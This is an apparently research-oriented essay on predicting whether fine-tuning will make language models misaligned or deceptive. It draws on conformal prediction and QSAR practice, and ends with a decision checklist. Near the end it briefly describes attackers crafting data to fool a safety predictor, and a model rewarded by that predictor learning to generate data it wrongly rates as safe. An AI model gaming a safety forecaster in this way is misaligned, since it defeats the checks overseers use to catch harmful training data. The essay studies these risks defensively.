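In reinforcement learning, the model's answers change as it trains, so a gradient computed at the start soon goes out of date. When Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to solve maths problems, AdamW and Muon gave similar results, and average scores on six other benchmarks changed by at most about one point. This suggests the choice of optimizer matters little for that kind of training. But the reward was for correct maths answers and the benchmarks measured skills, so the result is weak evidence about honesty or about rewards that a model could obtain by cheating.

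Distillation is a more relevant comparison, though it isn't quite reinforcement learning. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model misaligned and used it to train student models on harmless prompts in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learned from the teacher's answers. In off-policy distillation, it also learned the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored the tokens.

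Misalignment passed to the students in all three cases. It was stronger with on-policy distillation than with supervised fine-tuning, even though the on-policy student never trained on anything the teacher had written. On-policy distillation, like reinforcement learning, has no fixed answers for a predictor to read, and a forecast made for supervised fine-tuning would probably underestimate the misalignment. Changing the training data affected how much misalignment the student acquired, while the teacher determined which topics and tasks it affected most. The descriptors for distillation should therefore include the teacher's misalignment rate.

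Few studies directly compare supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same side effect. One difficulty is deciding what would make the two equivalent, since they use different data and losses. The fairest option is probably to compare models that have learned the intended task equally well.

### Could the loss replace the recipe?

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* suggests that most details of the recipe may not matter. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during the run. They hoped to find a schedule that fitted the data equally well with less misalignment. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss was also better aligned, and recorded the largest gap in alignment.

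With only 24 test questions, the largest gap was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, it was about 1.5 to 4 points, small enough to be noise. Training loss predicted misalignment fairly well, as runs with lower loss were usually more misaligned. The pattern was similar in most of the experiments with other data and models.

This is good evidence that the schedule matters mainly through the loss it reaches, but it is too narrow to show that the same holds for the whole recipe, which would let a predictor replace the learning rate, the number of passes and the batch size with the loss alone. The schedule experiment used one model, one dataset and only LoRA, and it varied neither the rank nor the type of optimizer. The correlation between loss and alignment was 0.84 on questions about harmful topics but only 0.51 on general user questions, where loss explains about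 a quarter of the variation.

The largest-gap measure also counts only pairs that go against the trend. For example, one run might have slightly lower loss than another and be 15 points less aligned. This pair wouldn't count, although it would show that runs with nearly equal loss can behave quite differently.

Both solutions in the linear example had a loss of zero, so loss can't be enough when the optimizer changes. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a difference of this kind in Qwen3-8B when it measured how sharply the loss curved around the checkpoint with the best validation loss from each run. By one measure, the curvature was 1.2 to 2.8 times lower with Muon than with AdamW. It is unknown whether this affects behaviour. The results on LoRA rank are a stronger warning, because full fine-tuning presumably fits the number sequences at least as well as a rank-1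 adapter but doesn't pass on the preference.

Loss is also hard to use in practice because nobody knows its final value before training. A developer would have to forecast the loss first and the behaviour second, and errors in the first forecast would carry over to the second. This may still be worthwhile, since loss usually follows a smooth curve and a short probe could help predict it. Loss is safest for comparing runs that share a target model, dataset, optimizer and rank. It could then replace the schedule and perhaps the learning rate as a descriptor, but the optimizer and rank should remain separate descriptors.

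### Seed variation sets a floor

Differences between repeated runs limit how accurate, on average, a forecast made before training can be. The random seed affects the order of the examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of the adapter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored from 0.73 to 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. A range of 0.09 among five runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04, so even the best possible forecast would typically miss a single run by about that much.

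Ordinary skills also vary with the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 across five seeds on one language task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points of accuracy. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that even repeating a run with the same seed doesn't reproduce its exact numbers.

Which variation counts as noise depends on the predictor's inputs. Nief and colleagues found that the strength of subliminal learning varied much more between datasets generated with different seeds than between training runs on the same dataset. A predictor given the actual numbers in each dataset could in principle predict the differences between datasets, but if its only input is that a cat-loving teacher model wrote the numbers, those differences are noise and raise the lowest error it can reach.

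Few studies repeat their runs often enough to measure the floor. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes this to the cost of fine-tuning large models, and uses three seeds itself. If the results follow a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is this uncertain:

| Number of seeds | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
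|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

Two seeds can reveal that a result is unstable, but they give almost no information about how much it varies. Five give a rough idea, and a usable estimate takes at least ten. If results vary across seeds by similar amounts on different datasets, pooling the datasets means fewer seeds are needed on each. Three seeds on each of ten datasets give about the same precision as 21 seeds on one, and cover more kinds of data. But pooling datasets that never cause the behaviour with datasets that sometimes do would make the noise look too small.

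With this estimate, a developer can separate a predictor's own error from the noise between seeds. If its forecasts typically miss single runs by 5 points and the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points, the predictor's own error is √(5² − 4²) = 3 points. Even a perfect predictor would typically miss by 4 points. This limit is harder to see in pass-or-fail forecasts, but the same noise explains why some side effects in DSSE-1 vanished when the same model was retrained.

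Seed variation also limits what the recipe experiments can show. With a standard deviation of 4 points and three seeds per optimizer, the measured difference between two optimizers would have to be about 9 points to be statistically significant. A team would need around a dozen runs with each optimizer to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

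## What to do with a prediction outside the domain

A predictor still returns a number when the planned run uses an optimizer, data mixture or model size that nobody has tested it on. The developer can ignore the forecast or report it with a wider interval. Failing that, they can run a small pilot, or train the model fully and audit it before anyone uses it.

A wider interval helps only if every value in it leads to the same decision. For a company with a 5% limit on misaligned answers, a forecast of 20 to 60% is enough to reject the dataset, but a forecast of 0 to 60% doesn't help. The company could then run part of the training as a pilot, or complete the training and audit the resulting model.

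Drug makers face a similar choice with impurities that might damage DNA. Under the international guideline ICH M7, they can replace a laboratory test with two QSAR predictions, one based on expert rules and one on statistics. According to *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship*, an impurity needs no further testing if neither method finds a warning sign. If the methods disagree, or the impurity is outside the domain, experts can decide the result, but the guideline doesn't specify how. According to *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, the drug maker may then have to do nothing more, test the impurity, or keep it below a set limit.

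Requiring two different predictors, such as one that reads the data and one that uses hidden states, would be sensible for fine-tuning too. Expert review would be harder to carry over from chemistry. There, according to *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions*, it can raise the accuracy of predictions to about the reproducibility of the laboratory test. But the machine-learning researchers who judged the datasets of Ye and colleagues did only 13 points better than guessing.

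### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases for which a team accepts the forecast. A stricter rule usually lowers both the coverage and the error among accepted forecasts. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender (2019), in *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery*, give an example with compounds that may block hERG, a channel in heart muscle. Their model consists of many decision trees that vote, and they accepted a prediction only if enough of the trees agreed:

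| Predictions | Compounds | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,242 | 24 | 1.9% |
| Not accepted | 359 | 88 | 24.5% |
| All | 1,601 | 112 | 7.0% |

Abstaining on 22% of the compounds cut the overall error rate by almost three quarters, but it made the accepted predictions worse for active compounds, the ones a chemist most needs to catch. All 24 remaining errors were active compounds that the model called inactive, and only 28 active compounds had accepted predictions. The model was therefore wrong on 86% of those 28, compared with 59% of all active compounds.

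The same could easily happen with fine-tuning forecasts, because failures are a minority there, as in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. A team that chooses its rule by overall error may accept mostly forecasts of "no problem", so it should count missed failures separately.

### What abstaining costs

*QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (Pearce and Ibrahim, 2025) shows how much a domain check can discard. Pearce and Ibrahim built a QSAR model that predicts whether a molecule has a smell, and used it to guide a generative model that invents new molecules. The QSAR model gave 18,992 of these a probability above 99% of having a smell. A molecule counted as inside the domain if its similarity to the nearest molecule in the QSAR model's training data reached a cutoff. A cutoff of about 0.25 kept 93.0% of the 18,992 molecules, 0.35 kept 68.5% and 0.40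 kept 55.7%. Pearce and Ibrahim used 0.35 to select candidates, and describe it as simply a round value between the other two.

Coverage also fell as the molecules became more novel. These are the results at 0.35 for molecules that contain a ring:

| Type of molecule | Inside the domain |
|---|---|
| Copy of a known molecule | 100% |
| New, with a core from the QSAR's training data | 81.2% |
| New, with a core from a general chemical database | 50.8% |
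| New, with a core found in none of the collections | 35.4% |
| New, with a core found only in a separate catalogue of odorants | 33.0% |

Real odorants share cores with the molecules in the last row, which gives those molecules some independent support, but the check rejected two thirds of them. This is hard to avoid when the domain is defined by similarity to the training data. If a developer abstains on every unfamiliar dataset, the forecasts they lose will likewise be mostly for new kinds of data. The study doesn't measure how the new molecules smell, so it shows how many predictions abstaining discards but not how many errors it prevents.

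The predictor's confidence could not replace the domain check, because the QSAR gave every one of these candidates a probability above 99%, including those outside the domain. The generative model's separate estimate of the same probability, learned from the QSAR, averaged 0.818 inside the domain and 0.777 outside it, a difference too small to be useful. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) reports that abstention was more common for molecules in regions where outcomes vary than for novel ones. A rule based on uncertainty may therefore catch some activity cliffs but still accept forecasts for very unfamiliar cases.

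Being inside the domain also isn't evidence of safety. Pearce and Ibrahim searched their candidate compounds for chemically reactive groups that could make the compounds dangerous to inhale. Of the reactive compounds, 81.1% were inside the domain, compared with 68.5% of all candidates. The domain shows only where smell predictions are reliable. Similarly, TuneAhead might accurately predict a model's exam score after training on a dataset that also makes the model dishonest.

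### Split conformal prediction

A domain check accepts or rejects a forecast, but it doesn't say how wrong the forecast might be. Conformal prediction uses past errors to put an interval around each forecast, with a stated probability of containing the outcome. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction:

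1. Build the predictor on one set of cases and then leave it unchanged.
2. Apply it to n other cases with known outcomes, the calibration cases, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a confidence level of 1 − α, take the error q at position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case with forecast f, report the interval f ± q. If k is larger than n, the interval is infinite, which for a behaviour rate means 0 to 100%.

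The method assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the probability that it is among the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This holds even for a bad predictor, but its intervals will be wide.

The eight forecasts that Wang, Xu and colleagues made for Qwen3-14B can serve as a small example. Their errors, in percentage points, were 0.55, 1.8, 2.8, 4.2, 5.4, 7.25, 76.4 and 79.6. Using the sixth error gives an interval of ±7.25 points with a confidence of 6/9, or 67%. Using the seventh raises the confidence to 78% but widens the interval to ±76.4 points. This is only an illustration, because the eight forecasts cover two endpoints and the researchers tuned α separately for each. (Their α is the strength of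 the push, not the one in the steps above.)

Chemists use conformal prediction on a large scale. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender mention a model that gave intervals for how readily 91 million compounds dissolve in fat, typically ±0.39 log units at 80% confidence. Results for potency were less useful. In a comparison on 29 datasets covering potency and other properties, the method with the narrowest intervals widened them where the decision trees disagreed, and they still spanned 1.65 log units on average, a factor of about 45. The width was also a poor guide to the error on a single compound.

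The confidence level applies to the average over all cases, so predictions for a rare class can be wrong more often than it implies. In *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026), predictions of whether compounds enter the brain included the right answer for only 64.8% of the rarer class. When the test compounds had new cores, this fell to 61.3%. Calibrating each class separately raised it to 94.1%. A team forecasting failures should do the same, although it will then have fewer calibration cases for each class. The method will also sometimes return both outcomes because it can't rule out either.

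### Stronger models and unusual datasets

Exchangeability fails when a team knows in advance that the new case is different. Suppose the team calibrates a prediction interval on twelve models and wants a forecast for a stronger one. If errors grow with capability, the new error will probably be larger than most of the old ones, and the interval will miss more often than its stated coverage implies. Exchangeability also fails if the team asks for a forecast because a dataset looks strange.

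Choosing a dataset by its forecast also breaks the guarantee. If a team makes forecasts for 100 datasets and picks the one with the lowest predicted harm, it is more likely to pick one whose harm the predictor has underestimated. Conformal selection is designed for picking from a list and limits the expected share of wrong picks, but its standard version also requires exchangeable cases.

This assumption has failed in chemistry. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender report that intervals became useless when predictors trained on inactive compounds were applied to active ones. *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance* reports that most toxicity predictors that had been valid on familiar compounds included the right answer in their predictions much less often for newer compounds or those from other sources.

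### What twelve models can support

Chen and colleagues have thousands of outcomes, but from only 17 target models. Two runs on the same model tend to have similar errors, so a developer with a new model can't treat past runs as exchangeable with the planned one. Treating whole models as exchangeable is more reasonable.

Lee and colleagues adapt the method to this situation. With K calibration models, each model gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its runs. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite error, which stands for the new model. The interval must include errors with a total weight of at least 1 − α. With twelve calibration models, the finite errors have a total weight of 12/13, so confidence above about 92% can't be guaranteed with a finite interval.

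The number of datasets makes no difference to this limit. A thousand runs on each of the twelve models would show very precisely how those models behave, but the thirteenth could still be the most unusual, and the chance of that is 1 in 13. The limit for other numbers of models is:

| Calibration models | Highest guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83% |
| 12 | 92% |
| 17 | 94% |
| 19 | 95% |
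| 99 | 99% |

Intervals are already very wide just below the limit. With twelve calibration models, a 90% interval has to span 97.5% of the weighted calibration errors. The calibration models also have to be separate from those used to build the predictor. Chen and colleagues fitted their forecaster to twelve models, which leaves five for calibration and lowers the limit to 83%. Those five were the strongest in the benchmark, so even this figure wouldn't apply to a model stronger than all of them.

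The same problem applies to datasets. The nine test datasets in that benchmark come from four sources. If a new source is exchangeable with those four, the limit is 4/5, or 80%, no matter how many versions of each dataset the team tests.

### Correcting for a known difference

Weighted conformal prediction relaxes the assumption by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, define the weight w(x) as how common the descriptors x are among new cases, divided by how common they are among calibration cases. The error of calibration case i then gets a share of

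w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)],

and the infinite error gets the share with w(x), the weight of the new case, on top.

Researchers tested weighted prediction intervals on measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings. Ordinary 90% intervals contained 90.2% of outcomes when the test data resembled the calibration data, but only 82.2% when the researchers changed the mix of descriptors in the test data. Weighting raised this to 90.8%. The researchers knew the correct weights because they had created the change.

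A developer would have to estimate the weights from many examples of the new kind of case, but one new model is only one example. The new descriptors must also occur among the calibration cases. If every past run used AdamW, no weighting can adjust the interval for another optimizer. Finally, the same descriptors must lead to the same distribution of outcomes as before, which would not hold if new models responded differently to data for unrecorded reasons.

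Weighting also reduces the effective size of a small collection. Suppose a team has one calibration run on each of twelve models. The ten weak models each get a weight of 1, and the two strong models and the new model each get a weight of 10. The infinite error then gets 10/40 of the total weight, so the highest guaranteed confidence falls from 92% to 75%. By a common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², the twelve runs are equivalent to about 4.3 equally weighted runs.

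Another approach is to weight past cases by outcome. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) uses this method to predict the solubility of compounds and gets more reliable intervals. The method requires an estimate of how common each outcome is among the new cases. For fine-tuning, the team would have to know roughly how often failures emerge in the new model, which is much of what the team wants to find out.

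### What a pilot adds

A few runs on the new model can help more than reweighting old ones. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) use about half of the early results from a new group (here, the new model) to adjust the predictions for that group, and the rest for calibration.

With 20 runs on each of twelve calibration models, four pilot runs on the new model would raise the highest guaranteed confidence only from 92.3% to 92.6%, and ten would raise it to 94.4%. The pilot runs are probably more valuable for adjusting forecasts. If their results are consistently six points above the forecasts, the team can raise its later forecasts for that model. This would be especially useful for Chen and colleagues' forecaster, which has almost no information about how a particular model responds to training.

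The guarantee holds only if the pilot runs and the planned run are of the same kind. A pilot that uses 1% of the data or stops early doesn't meet this condition. In fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, misalignment became detectable only late in training, so a pilot that stopped early could have missed it.

### Objections to borrowing from QSAR

Fine-tuning has no agreed list of descriptors. Split conformal prediction partly avoids this problem because it needs only forecasts and outcomes. But without good descriptors, a team can't judge whether a new case is exchangeable with the old ones, or calculate weights. Chemists don't start with a perfect list either; Pearce and Ibrahim calculated 1,828 descriptors and kept 370. But they had 1,924 molecules, far more than the number of target models anyone has tested.

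Collecting outcomes requires training runs, but this is less serious for small runs because one run can provide outcomes for many behaviours. Chen and colleagues measured 16 failure modes, and their forecaster stopped improving at about 1,000 cases. The shortage of models is harder to fix. Calibration requires only forecasts and outcomes, so companies could share these without releasing their models or data. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender mention a method for combining conformal predictors from several owners who keep their data private. For this to work in fine-tuning, the companies would have to agree on an endpoint to measure.

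Models also change every year, so past errors go out of date. In the study of toxicity predictors, replacing the calibration cases with newer ones generally brought the intervals closer to their stated confidence level, and often all the way to it. A fine-tuning team could similarly recalibrate by fine-tuning each new generation of models on a fixed set of datasets. The calibration would always be slightly behind the newest model, but this may not matter much if errors change slowly.

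There is no good statistical reply to the objection that someone may build a dataset to mislead the predictor. Ye and colleagues' search already produces misleading datasets. These datasets often have modest effects, which limits the harm but doesn't make the forecasts more trustworthy. An attacker who can query a predictor could search for harmful data that it rates as safe, and its past error rate would not be evidence of its accuracy on that data.

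The problem can also arise without an attacker. Chen and colleagues suggest that their forecaster could eventually be used to reward a model for generating data predicted to be safe. The model might then learn to produce data that the forecaster wrongly rates as safe. Pearce and Ibrahim faced a milder version in chemistry, because they trained their generator to take account of the QSAR's predictions. They added separate checks for domain and reactivity, and propose experiments on the molecules that pass. In fine-tuning, the equivalent of those experiments is to train on the data and audit the model.

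### A checklist for one forecast

The company that planned full fine-tuning on 200,000 examples and received a forecast of a 12% probability of increased deception would get as far as step 4 below, because its dataset size and training method are both new to the forecaster.

1. Write down the exact target model, the final dataset, the complete training recipe, the endpoint and the highest rate of the behaviour you would accept.
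2. Check that the predictor was validated on the same endpoint, including the test prompts and the judge. If not, ignore the forecast and go to step 8.
3. Find out where the data came from. If you don't trust the source, or if someone used this predictor to search for or generate the data, go to step 9.
4. Compare the model, data and recipe with the validated conditions. Include the proportions of the mixture, the order of training, the optimizer and the LoRA rank. If any of these is new, go to step 8.
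5. Find the most similar past runs and look at the predictor's errors on them. If the errors are larger than you can tolerate, or similar datasets had very different outcomes, go to step 8.
6. Count the calibration models and the independent sources of data, not the runs. If K is the smaller number, K/(K + 1) is a rough upper limit on your confidence. If this is too low for the decision, go to step 8.
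7. Calculate an interval from errors on single runs, so that it includes seed variation. Check separately how often such intervals miss real failures. If the whole interval is on one side of your limit, act on the forecast. Otherwise, continue.
8. Run a pilot with the planned recipe, on the target model if you can afford it. Use several seeds, train on ordinary data for comparison, and include test prompts that resemble the training data. If the results are clear and the pilot is close enough to the full run, act on them.
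9. If the question is still open, either drop the dataset or carry out the full training and audit the model before anyone uses it.
10. Record the forecast and the outcome of every run you carry out, including those where the forecast was right, and add them to the calibration cases.
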